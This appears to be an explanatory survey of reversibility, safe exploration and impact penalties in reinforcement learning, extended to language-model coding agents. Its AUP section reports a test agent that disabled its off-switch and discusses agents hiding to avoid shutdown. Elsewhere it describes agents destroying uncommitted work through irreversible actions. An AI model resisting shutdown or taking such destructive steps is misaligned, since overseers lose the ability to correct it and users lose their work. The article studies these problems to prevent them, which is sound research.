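# From impact measures and safe exploration to reversibility in language-model agents

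## What does it mean for an agent's action to be reversible?

An action is reversible if someone can later restore the state that preceded it. This matters in artificial intelligence because an agent that acts by itself will make mistakes, and a mistake that someone can undo usually does far less harm than a permanent one. Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Between 2012 and 2021, reinforcement learning researchers developed exploration methods that preserve the ability to return to earlier states, penalties for damage that a task did not require, and measures of the options an agent leaves open. They tested these ideas mostly in small simulated worlds. Language-model agents now edit files, send email and spend money for people, which raises the same concern in a much messier setting.

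### Agents and the worlds they act in

A language model by itself produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program lets it call tools, such as a command shell, a browser or an email account, and feeds each result back so the model can choose the next call. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines an agent as an AI system with tools for taking actions. It also cites the programmer Simon Willison's shorter definition, a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

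Anthropic had Claude classify tool calls from its customers' agents, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where undoing is unusually easy, so the share may well be higher in other fields. The share is also much higher when counting tools instead of calls. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) drew up draft labels for 536 tools and marked 115 of the 203 that change anything as irreversible. The gap may arise because agents seldom use the irreversible tools, but the two works also define irreversibility differently.

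Reinforcement learning describes an agent's world as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states (the ways the world can be), a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so any history that matters must be part of the state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and the agent learns by searching for a policy that yields the most reward over time.

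Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a set of small MDPs for testing safety. Each is a grid of at most ten cells by ten, on which the agent moves up, down, left or right. In one of them, a box blocks the agent's way. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal cell and loses one point per step. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. On a longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and could still push it back. The reward doesn't depend on the box, so an agent that maximises reward takes the shortest route. Leike and colleagues score the result with a second function, hidden from the agent, that subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a wall.

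If we draw states as circles and actions as arrows between them, an action is reversible when some path of arrows leads from the state it produces back to the state where it began. For example, an agent that pushes a box to the right can undo the push if another arrow leads back to the box's starting place. If it instead pushes the box down into a corner, and no arrow leads out of that state, the action is irreversible.

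The drawing leaves out the agent's position. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, a post about measuring side effects, observed that once the box has moved in either direction, the agent and the box cannot both return to their starting places. The long route is therefore reversible if the state includes only the box's position, but neither route is reversible if the state also includes the agent's. Any claim of reversibility depends on which features of the world make up the state.

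*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides a language-model agent's state into its context and the world state. The context is the text of the agent's instructions, reasoning and tool results. Because it is data, a program can always roll it back by cutting the text short. The world state consists of what the agent has changed outside its context, and only some of those changes can be undone. For example, cutting a sent email out of the context doesn't remove it from the recipient's inbox.

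### Reversible actions, side effects and impact

Researchers have defined reversibility with varying strictness. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must learn without anyone resetting them to the start, defines a state as irreversible if no sequence of admissible actions returns the system to its starting states. This all-or-nothing test suits cases such as a robot dropping an object out of reach. *Learning to Undo* (2025) treats reversibility as a matter of degree by estimating the probability that the agent returns to a state within K steps of taking a given action there. Its program records a 1 for each return and a 0 otherwise, and the running average converges on that probability. The estimate reflects how often the agent goes back under its current behavior, which can be far less often than it could, so an unlocked door that the agent never happens to walk back through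 scores the same as one that locks behind it.

Zhai and colleagues define reversibility algebraically. An action is reversible if it has an inverse, a second action that returns the world exactly to its earlier state. For example, creating a file can be undone by deleting it. When the deletion comes first, whether it can be undone depends on the circumstances. They list deleting unique data without a backup as irreversible, even though the command is the same one that undoes the creation of a file.

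On a working computer, reversibility requires more than a path back that exists in principle. Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state must exist, the actor must already have the power to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A definition that works for both gridworlds and offices needs conditions of this kind. An action is reversible if a named actor can return to the earlier state within a stated time and cost. The definition has to name the actor because an administrator with last night's backup can restore a file that the agent cannot, and it has to state the time because a restoration that takes three weeks is little use to someone with a deadline tomorrow.

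Some actions cannot be undone but can be compensated for. A refund, for example, returns the money without erasing the purchase. Both works put such actions in a separate class. Waghmare and Sufi's scale runs from R0 (no effect) through R1 (restorable), R2 (compensable) and R3 (hard to recover) to R4 (irreversible).

A side effect is a change that the task did not require and the designer did not want. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) framed side effects as one of five research problems behind accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour from poorly designed systems. Suppose a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If the quickest path goes through a vase, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list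 everything. Amodei and colleagues proposed a more general approach, such as penalising "change to the environment". They thought this might work because side effects are similar across tasks (a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both leave the furniture standing) and because people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a random disturbance is more likely to do harm than good. They did not settle how to define "change" formally.

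Amodei and colleagues treated safe exploration as a separate problem from side effects, because it arises even when the reward is right. A learning agent has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and some of those results are permanent. A cleaning robot should experiment with mopping, but it should not put a wet mop in a socket. When the dangers are few and known in advance, designers can write rules to avoid them, such as making a helicopter climb whenever it gets too near the ground. One of the more general approaches they listed was to keep the agent within a region of states where its actions are reversible. Safe exploration already had a sizeable literature in 2016, while side effects had much less. The paper's contribution was to present both as problems that researchers could now study through experiments on ordinary machine-learning systems.

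Impact is the broadest of these notions: how much the agent has changed the world, whether or not anyone wanted the change. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the usual penalty as

R(sₜ) = R_spec(sₜ) − λ · d(sₜ, bₜ)

Here sₜ is the state at time t, R_spec is the reward the designer wrote, bₜ is a baseline (such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing), d measures the distance between the two states, and λ is the weight on that distance. The best-known choices of d are relative reachability, which counts states that have become harder to reach, and attainable utility preservation (AUP), which tracks how well the agent could still pursue other goals. Lindner and colleagues point out that impact can be negative, neutral or positive, and that measuring only its size doesn't distinguish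 between these.

Krakovna's examples distinguish irreversible effects from side effects. A robot that breaks a vase it could have walked around has caused an irreversible side effect. A cooking robot that breaks eggs for an omelette also has an irreversible impact on the eggs, but this is not a side effect because the task requires it. Harm varies independently of both. Suppose an agent removes a colleague's access to a system the night before a deadline and restores it the next morning. The permissions are fully restored, but the colleague has missed the deadline. Deleting the only copy of an old test log that nobody will ever read is irreversible and harms no one. Waghmare and Sufi accordingly do not treat reversibility as a measure of severity, and Krakovna concedes that some effects may matter even when they close off no future options.

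### A shared repository

Coding agents are a good example of these distinctions, and a common one. Anthropic reported in 2026 that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on the code-hosting site GitHub had more than doubled since late 2025. Suppose a software team keeps its code in a repository, a folder whose history the program Git records, and everyone works in the same copy on a server. Someone asks an agent to tidy the repository. A colleague's unfinished work there consists of an hour of unsaved typing in a file open in an editor, saved changes to a second file, and a new file of notes. None of this work is in Git's history yet.

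Work enters that history when someone "adds" files to a staging area and then makes a commit, which stores a snapshot. Committed work is very hard to lose. The blog The Universe of Discourse (2022) describes a repository as an append-only filesystem, in which even a command that seems to amend a commit writes a new one and leaves the old one in place. However, according to a course from the research centre GFZ Potsdam (2021), people have about two weeks to recover work they have committed, or at least added.

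If the agent only reads files, there is nothing to undo.

If the agent edits a file, undoing the edit requires a copy of the file from just before it. The last commit isn't enough for the colleague's second file, because it predates the saved changes. Restoring even a perfect copy can do damage if the colleague has kept working since the agent's edit. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with four versions of a text file in which another writer changed a separate paragraph after the agent's edit. Restoring the whole saved copy erased the later work every time. A merge that removed only the agent's edit preserved the later work every time, but when both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged.

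Deleting a committed file is easy to reverse because Git can restore it. *Undoing Things*, a chapter of Git's handbook, warns that anything lost before a commit is "likely never to be seen again". Recovering the uncommitted notes would therefore require a backup outside Git.

A Git reset moves the current branch to a chosen commit. According to Git's manual page, a "soft" reset leaves the files alone, while a "hard" reset discards every uncommitted change to the files Git tracks and deletes any untracked file that stands in the way. Git stores the branch's old position, so the agent can move the branch back after a hard reset, but this does not restore the colleague's saved but uncommitted changes. The hour of unsaved typing would survive the reset because it is in the editor's memory, and Git works on the disk. It would be at greater risk if the agent also closed windows while tidying. In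 Waghmare and Sufi's browser tests, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved plain text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored unsaved text in a rich editor.

The soft reset is also the documented way to undo a commit, but the experiments again showed exceptions. When the commit had concluded a pending merge, the reset restored the files but not Git's record of the pending merge. When another contributor had committed after the agent, resetting by one commit removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

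A push sends commits to a server from which other people copy them. The usual way to undo a mistaken push is a "revert", which adds a new commit that cancels the old one, as Syncfusion explains in its guide to Git. This corrects the files but leaves the mistake in the history. Rewriting the history and forcing it onto the server hides the mistake there, but causes trouble for everyone who has already copied the old history. GitHub's *How to undo (almost) anything with Git* (2015) begins by noting that "undo" can mean many slightly different things.

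The last action on the list is an email telling the team that the tidying is done. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class deliberate delivery to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message, but it is unclear whether teammates count as outsiders. Ratings of other actions differ too. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the pair's draft labels with help from an AI system, only 75 of the new ratings matched the drafts, and most of the others were more severe.

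Two questions follow. The first is whether the research of 2012 to 2021 shaped the safeguards that now stop a coding agent before a hard reset, or whether their designers reached them independently. The evidence so far is mixed. Waghmare and Sufi cite relative reachability among their precedents, whereas Zhai and colleagues compare their classes to a 1987 method for long database transactions. The second question is why reversibility is so hard to estimate outside toy worlds. Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* gives part of the answer: judging how easily an action can be reversed requires a working knowledge of the environment's physics, and a standard reinforcement-learning agent has no adequate model of it. A complete model of the box world would be a short table. Before deleting the notes in the shared folder, an agent would need to find out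 that Git holds no copy, whether any backup has run since the colleague wrote them, and whether the colleague still needs them.

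## How can an agent explore without losing the way back?

An agent in an unfamiliar environment doesn't know which actions it can undo, and it cannot safely find out by trying everything. Methods for safe exploration are meant to let the agent try something new only when it can probably get back afterwards.

### Why exploration guarantees assume a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call an MDP ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy. The agent can then eventually recover from any mistake. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, give a stricter textbook definition, under which every fixed policy must settle into the same set of recurring states. Two rooms with an open door between them meet the first definition but not the second, because an agent whose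 policy is to stand still will stay forever in the room where it started. The looser definition is the relevant one for deciding whether an agent could return.

Many exploration algorithms come with a proof that the agent will learn to act well in a reasonable time. They usually add a bonus for the unfamiliar. R-MAX, for example, adds the largest possible reward to every transition that the agent doesn't yet know well, and then plans as usual. The proofs assume ergodicity because an agent drawn into a bad state by a bonus loses only time if it can leave. If it can't leave, it learns nothing more about the rest of the world, and the guarantee no longer holds.

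Physical systems are rarely ergodic. A model helicopter cannot repair itself after a crash, and a skier can descend into a valley that has no lift. Averages can hide this kind of loss. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses a point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1% chance that someone in a crowd destroys the robot, while a safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route looks better on a single trip, averaging about 89 points to the safe route's 80. But a robot on the direct route completes only 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed, earning 8,910 points in total. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and keeps earning.

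### Keeping the chance of return above a threshold

Moldovan and Abbeel don't assume that the world is ergodic. They require the agent to preserve its way home with a probability that the designer chooses. The agent starts in a home state s₀ with a belief β, a probability distribution over the ways its environment might work. It follows an outbound policy until a random recall time T, such as the moment when a helicopter runs low on fuel, and then switches to a return policy. The outbound policy is "δ-safe" if there is a return policy π_r for which

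E_β [ Pr(the agent reaches s₀ from S_T by following π_r) ] ≥ δ

Here S_T is the agent's state when it is recalled, and E_β averages over the belief. With δ = 0.98, the agent may explore freely as long as it would get home at least 98% of the time.

The order of the terms matters, because one return policy has to work in every environment that the agent considers possible. Suppose the way out of a canyon is equally likely to be to the north or to the west. A way out exists, but the agent would have to guess which it is, so entering the canyon is unsafe. Planning with average dynamics doesn't work either. Suppose a slope is equally likely to be always climbable or never climbable. A rover at the bottom has a 50% chance of being stuck for good. Averaging misses this risk because it treats each attempt as a separate 50% chance of success, so a rover that keeps trying would almost certainly get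 up eventually.

This definition is exact but hard to compute. Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether δ-safe policies exist is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case in a practical time. Their proof encodes a standard logic puzzle, 3SAT, as a journey home. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each with three true-or-false variables (some of them negated), and solving it means finding values that make at least one entry in every clause true. In the encoded world, the road home passes through the clauses in turn, and the agent can leave a state only if that state's entry is true. The agent's belief gives equal weight to every combination of values. The agent has some chance of getting home exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so checking whether the outing is safe is as hard as solving the puzzle. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model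 in Safe Exploration* (2026) uses a different formulation but meets the same difficulty. It reduces part of its problem to another NP-hard puzzle and also uses an approximation instead of an exact solution.

Moldovan and Abbeel's approximation replaces the many possible environments with a single average one, and then subtracts a penalty wherever the dynamics are uncertain. For action a in state s, the penalty is

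σ(s, a) = Σ_s′ E_β [ min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)) ]

where P is the uncertain transition probability and p is its average. The penalty is zero when the agent knows what the action does, and negative otherwise. With the penalty included, the calculation gives a lower bound on the true chance of return. The program first finds the best return policy, which yields a bound for every state. It then finds the outbound policy that collects the most exploration bonus while keeping the overall bound above δ. Both are problems that standard linear programming can solve. After each step, the program updates the belief with what the agent has seen and repeats the calculation.

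One of Moldovan and Abbeel's small grids shows the effect of the penalty. Every square has a height from 1 to 5, and each height is equally likely until the agent sees the square from a neighbouring one. The agent can drop any distance but can climb only one level at a time, and a failed climb leaves it where it was. After a step east, the way home crosses an unseen square. One of its five possible heights would block the agent, so the true chance of return is 0.8.

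In the average environment, the crossing succeeds on 80% of attempts and the agent can keep trying. The value v of the position then satisfies v = 0.8 + 0.2v, so v = 1, and a one-in-five chance of being trapped appears to carry no risk. For a move that succeeds with probability p, the penalty is −2p(1 − p), or −0.32 per attempt here. With the penalty included, v = −0.32 + 0.8 + 0.2v, so v = 0.6. The bound therefore puts the risk of failure at 0.4, twice the true risk of 0.2. This matches the grid result in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, where the agent does not go east at δ = 1.0 but does when δ is 0.6 or less.

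Suppose the agent could also step west, and that two of the five possible heights would block the way home from there.

| Step | True chance of return | Value from average dynamics | Lower bound with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| West | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the true chance of return allows the step east and forbids the step west, but the approximation forbids both. With a threshold of 0.5, the approximation allows the step east but still forbids the step west, even though the true chance of return from the west is 0.6. If the agent's belief is sound, the approximation can err only by forbidding steps that meet the threshold. A forbidden step may be allowed later if the agent sees the unknown square from another side and finds that the way home is open.

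In Moldovan and Abbeel's tests on randomly generated grids, agents with the safety constraint explored more of the map than agents without it, which tended to get stuck. Moldovan and Abbeel also simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using height data from an orbiting camera. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter places that it could not leave. Its score was how much it reduced its uncertainty about the terrain (the entropy of its height map) over 15,000 steps. The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater and scored 3,214. With the constraint, the rover could not explore at all at δ = 1.0, but its score rose as the constraint was loosened, from 7,680 at 0.98 to 12,660 at 0.90 and 35,975 at 0.70. A constraint that used average dynamics without the penalty did as badly as no constraint, even at 0.98. Planning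 each step took about 6 seconds at 0.98 and 1.6 seconds without the constraint.

The best score came from a rover that could accept up to a 30% risk of never getting back, which few owners of a real rover would tolerate. Even a threshold of 0.98 can allow much more than a 2% risk over a whole mission, because it limits only the risk of each plan. The program treats the rover's current state as its new home each time it plans. A rover that ran the full 2% risk fifty times would have a 36% chance of surviving all fifty.

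The method also needs a prior belief about the dynamics. On Mars, the orbital survey supplied one, along with an estimate of the survey's error. The prior has to link what the agent can observe about a place from a distance to what will happen when it gets there, since otherwise the agent could learn about a cliff only by going over it.

### Entering only states with a safe way out

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, make the problem easier by assuming that the agent already knows where every action leads. What it doesn't know is which states are safe. Each state s has a safety value r(s), which must not fall below a threshold h. The agent takes noisy measurements as it travels, and a Gaussian process (a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of error for places without measurements) extends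 them to nearby states. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, keeps a set of cleared states and adds a new state only if it meets all of these conditions:

- **Safe:** some cleared state s′ has a safety value of at least l(s′), with high confidence, and l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h. Here d is the distance between the two states, and L is the fastest rate at which safety can change with distance.
- **Reachable:** a single action leads to the new state from a cleared one.
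- **Returnable:** a path leads from the new state back to the cleared set, and every state along it is safe.

For example, if a cleared state is at least 5 units above the threshold and safety changes by at most 2 units per metre, every state within 2.5 metres meets the safety condition. The agent then travels to the cleared state it is most uncertain about, among those where a measurement could extend the set. It can get from any cleared state to any other without entering an unsafe one, so in effect it builds a growing ergodic region inside a world that may not be ergodic.

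Moldovan and Abbeel warned against defining safety through sets of states, because the same state and action can belong to both a safe policy and an unsafe one. In their counterexample, which relies on chance, an action that is acceptable once may be ruinous if the agent keeps repeating it. When the agent knows exactly where each action leads, a list of permitted states is enough to define safety. This also takes less computation, because the agent no longer has to solve a large linear program at every step.

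Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with high probability, SafeMDP never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything the agent can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. They tested it on a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars with a hill that the rover could not climb and a crater that it could not leave. SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds of measurement. Without the returnability condition, the rover quickly reached a state from which it could not safely continue. Without the safety condition, it crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted a slope that was too steep. A version that kept both conditions but didn't seek out measurements that could extend the cleared set stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

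In the experiment, Turchetta and colleagues used narrower margins of error than the proof requires, because a guarantee over the whole journey would have made the rover very conservative. Like Moldovan and Abbeel, they aimed for safety at each round instead. They also had to tune the statistical model to get both safety and useful exploration.

SafeMDP must start with a set of states known to be safe and connected, a map of where actions lead, and a limit on how abruptly safety can change. The method that Murali, Deka and Baumann published ten years later, in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026), still needs all of these. It replaces the Gaussian process, whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, with a local average that takes the same small amount of time to update after each one. In a simulation on terrain from the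 same part of Mars, it finished exploring in 0.79 seconds with no safety violations, compared with 10.73 seconds and one violation for a method that used Gaussian processes. The paper also reports 1,979 certified safe states against 674 for the Gaussian-process method, but the grid it describes has only 1,600 cells, so the first figure cannot be a count of distinct cells.

Other researchers have relaxed the assumption that every action has a predictable result. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) accepts a state if the agent can return from it to the cleared set without risking a step into danger, even if the number of attempts is random. Sometimes no route meets that standard. *Recovery Policies for Safe Exploration of Lunar* (2023) models a solar-powered rover whose faults occur at random, with no limit on how many can occur during a drive. A long enough run of faults could defeat any plan,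 so the paper looks for the policy most likely to get the rover to a safe region.

### Learning to reset

All of these methods need someone to supply a model of the environment, which may be impossible to write for a robot that pushes objects around a table. In *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017), the agent instead learns the way back by practising it. It trains a forward policy, which attempts the task, and a reset policy, which then tries to return the agent and its surroundings to their starting condition for the next attempt.

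While learning to reset, the agent learns a function Q_reset(s, a), which estimates how well the reset policy will do if the agent takes action a in state s. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, this value is the estimated probability of getting back. Before each forward action, the program compares the estimate with a threshold, Q_min. If the estimate is too low, the reset policy takes over instead, which Eysenbach and colleagues call an early abort. As the reset policy improves, more actions pass the test and the agent can explore further.

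An untrained estimate is unreliable for places the agent has never seen, so Eysenbach and colleagues train a group of estimators, usually 20, from different random initializations. In their main experiments, the agent aborts if any estimate falls below the threshold. With only one estimator, the agent failed to learn the pushing task and still needed many rescues.

Those rescues are "hard resets", in which a person (or, in these experiments, the simulator) puts everything back. The program triggers one after the reset policy has failed a set number of times in a row. These failures are only a practical sign of irreversibility, since a better policy might have found a way back.

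In a small gridworld, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% with little effect on how long the agent took to solve the task. In a simulated task where an arm pushes a puck and can knock it out of reach, the agent matched the final reward of ordinary training with half as many hard resets. A running robot on a cliff needed about a tenth as many and earned a much higher reward, apparently because it no longer spent its training time stuck at the bottom. When the reset policy was allowed a single attempt, the pushing task needed 64% fewer hard resets than ordinary training. Allowing four attempts reduced the number by a further factor of 2.5 but lowered the reward by up to a quarter.

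The threshold is harder to interpret here than in Moldovan and Abbeel's method. In the pushing and running tasks, the reset reward accumulates over time to a maximum of about 100, so a Q_min of 80 does not mean an 80% chance of return. The estimate is also unproven. It describes what the current reset policy can probably do, and it may be too high or too low for an unfamiliar state.

*Leave no Trace* works without a map or a safe set, but it requires hard resets during training and a reward that indicates whether the agent is back in its starting condition. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has entered that state, or a similar one, and needed a hard reset. Their method also counts every hard reset as equally bad, whether the robot has pushed a block off the table or broken a wine glass. Both are easy to undo in a simulator,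 but in the real world somebody has to replace the glass. The robot also has to judge from noisy sensors whether it has restored the scene, which is one reason reversibility is harder to judge in real environments. Later researchers have tried to avoid the agent's early mistakes by learning reversibility from recorded experience or by letting the agent ask for help.

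## How can a penalty measure what an agent has changed?

*Leave no Trace* treats all failed resets alike. An impact measure assigns a size to each change, so the agent can weigh damage against reward. It also applies to agents that have finished learning, which may cause damage even when they predict it accurately.

If the baseline is the state that would have followed had the agent done nothing, the designer must still decide how to measure the distance between two states and how heavily to penalize that distance.

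### The weight on the penalty

The usual penalty subtracts λ · d(s, b) from the task reward, where d(s, b) is the distance between the current state and the baseline. The weight λ sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of distance. If λ is zero, the agent ignores its impact, and if λ is very high, it does nothing, because doing nothing has no impact.

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) rely on the penalty's weight to separate side effects from changes the task requires. Suppose breaking a vase and breaking the eggs for an omelette each have an impact of 0.1. Walking through the vase saves the agent time worth 2 points, while the omelette earns 50 points. Any weight above 20 makes the agent walk around the vase, and any weight below 500 lets it break the eggs. A strict ban on irreversible actions would rule out the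 omelette however many points it earned. But a weight can separate the two actions only because the omelette earns more per unit of impact. If breaking the vase earned more, any weight low enough to allow the omelette would also allow breaking the vase.

### Counting the states that an agent can no longer reach

One way to measure impact is to ask how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

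reach(x, y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor no greater than 1. With γ = 1, this is the probability of ever getting there. With γ = 0.99, a state that is ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. The *unreachability* measure is then

d(s, b) = 1 − reach(s, b)

This measure reaches its maximum of 1 once the agent can no longer reach the baseline, so the agent gets the same penalty for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one. If its task requires one irreversible action, further irreversible actions add nothing to the penalty.

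*Relative reachability* takes every state into account:

d(s, b) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over all of them. The formula gives the average loss of reachability compared with doing nothing. Taking the maximum with zero prevents a gain in one state's reachability from cancelling a loss in another's.

In a simple example, the world contains a single file with no backup. The world has five possible states: the file is in folder A, B or C, or it is gone, with or without a note in its place. The file starts in folder A. An agent that does nothing can still reach all five states, but one that deletes the file can reach only the two in which it is gone. With γ = 1, the three lost states contribute 1 each, so the relative reachability penalty for deleting the file is 3/5, or 0.6. The penalty for moving the file to folder B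 is zero, because the agent can move it back.

A discount adds a small penalty for reversible changes. Suppose γ = 0.9 and moving the file, deleting it, and adding or removing the note each take one step. Moving the file to B now has an impact of 0.02, because the file is one step away from folder A, while deleting it has an impact of 0.56.

Relative reachability grows with the amount of damage, but by less each time. In a room full of vases where the state records which ones are intact, breaking the first vase puts half the states out of reach, for an impact of 0.5. Breaking the second brings the total to 0.75, and breaking the tenth adds only about 0.001.

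The box level in *AI Safety Gridworlds* was an early test for such measures. An agent that takes the short route and wedges the box in the corner earns 45 points, but its hidden score is 35. The longer route gives 43 for both scores. Leike and colleagues trained two standard deep reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to collect high reward and ignored whether the box could be moved back. Leike and colleagues expected this, since nothing in either algorithm discourages side effects. They also ruled out training on the hidden score, because they wanted a general method that would work in other environments.

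Language models make the same mistake when they are told as little about the purpose of the test. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, described the level in text to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash without mentioning safety. Told only to reach the target efficiently, they had median hidden scores of 38 and 35, and asking them to reason step by step did not help. Both reached 43 when they received a one-bit warning after each dangerous step and could revise their own instructions between rounds. The warnings came from the hidden score, so the models depended on a supervisor that could already identify dangerous steps. The warnings also had to be reliable, because Claude's score fell to 35 once 10% or more of the harmless steps set off false warnings.

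An impact measure is meant to work without such a supervisor. Krakovna and colleagues tested theirs with a simple agent that kept a table of values, training it for 10,000 episodes and averaging over 20 runs. They rescaled the hidden score so that the long route counted as 1 and the short route as 0. The agent scored 0 with either no penalty or the unreachability penalty, and close to 1 with relative reachability. Unreachability failed because neither route is reversible once the state includes the agent's position, so both carry the full penalty. Relative reachability distinguishes between the routes because a box in the corner rules out every state in which the box is somewhere else.

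The exact calculation compares every pair of states, and a world with a billion states has 10¹⁸ pairs. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact calculation is impractical for anything more complex than a gridworld. They suggest using a set of representative states instead, which raises the problem of how to choose them.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) describe designers as writing a reward, watching what the agent does and then correcting the reward. This works as long as the agent can still do well under the corrected reward. If a factory robot has already smashed an expensive machine, the correction comes too late. Nobody knows the corrected reward in advance, so Turner and colleagues have the agent preserve its ability to pursue a set of other goals, in the hope that this also preserves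 its ability to pursue the right one.

Their method is attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions. For each one, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the most it could expect to earn on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then devoted itself to that goal. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, the penalised reward is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

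The numerator adds up the changes in what the agent could attain. The denominator is the total it could attain after doing nothing. Dividing by this total keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

Suppose an office agent has two auxiliary goals, sorting the mail and compiling a report. If it does nothing, it can attain 10 on the first and 8 on the second. Deleting a file leaves the mail at 10 but lowers the report to 2. The change is |10 − 10| + |2 − 8| = 6 and the scale is 10 + 8 = 18, so the penalty is λ · 6/18 = λ/3, where λ is the penalty's weight. If deleting the file is worth 0.2 more to the task than doing nothing, the agent will reject the deletion once λ exceeds 0.6.

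If the action instead raised the value of the report from 8 to 14, the penalty would be the same. AUP penalises gains because an agent can gain abilities in ways that leave its designers with less control. For example, an agent that expects someone to switch it off could keep all its options by hiding. A measure that counts only losses would not penalise hiding, even though it would prevent the designers from correcting the agent. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that a penalty on gains can also discourage improvements that people want.

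Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five small levels. The agent earned 1 point for completing its task and lost 2 points on a hidden score for a side effect. Each of the 30 auxiliary goals gave every state a random value between 0 and 1, so the goals carried no information about the levels. Two levels tested for interference and offsetting, which depend mainly on the baseline. The other three showed the effect of the measure itself.

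| Agent | Leaves the box out of the corner | Avoids bumping into a person | Leaves the off-switch working |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No |
| AUP, counting losses only | Yes | Yes | No |
| AUP, counting losses and gains | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The AUP agent in the last row had a perfect model of the level and looked nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model and compared only the next step disabled the off-switch. After waiting one step it could still have disabled the switch, so the comparison showed almost no difference between waiting and disabling.

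Five of the 30 goals were enough for the AUP agents, even in the box level. Turner and colleagues conclude that the abilities to pursue different goals are correlated, so an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many. Otherwise, a designer would probably have to draw an enormous number of random goals before finding one that resembled "leave the box movable". AUP also needs only one learned function per goal, whereas relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states.

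In these levels, an agent with a penalty weight λ above 1 never finishes the task. Finishing ends the episode, after which the agent can attain nothing on any auxiliary goal. The change then equals the whole scale, so the reward for finishing is 1 − λ. Turner and colleagues suggest that a designer could start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does useful work. Krakovna and colleagues instead tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score. That is reasonable for comparing measures, but a designer in a new environment has no hidden score.

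### Leaving room for future tasks

Relative reachability and AUP both work on small levels, but neither formula includes a reason to count lost options as damage. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argue that lost options matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. For example, an agent that has broken a vase can no longer put flowers in it.

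Their method gives the agent a bonus for the future tasks it could still complete. Each possible future task consists of reaching one particular goal state, and every state is equally likely to be the goal. The bonus in state s is

β · D(s) · (1/|S|) · Σᵢ E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

where Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps from s to goal i, and β is the importance of future tasks compared with the current one. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that, as though every step had a 1 − γ chance of being the last. If the only future task is to return to the starting state, the bonus becomes an ordinary reward for reversibility.

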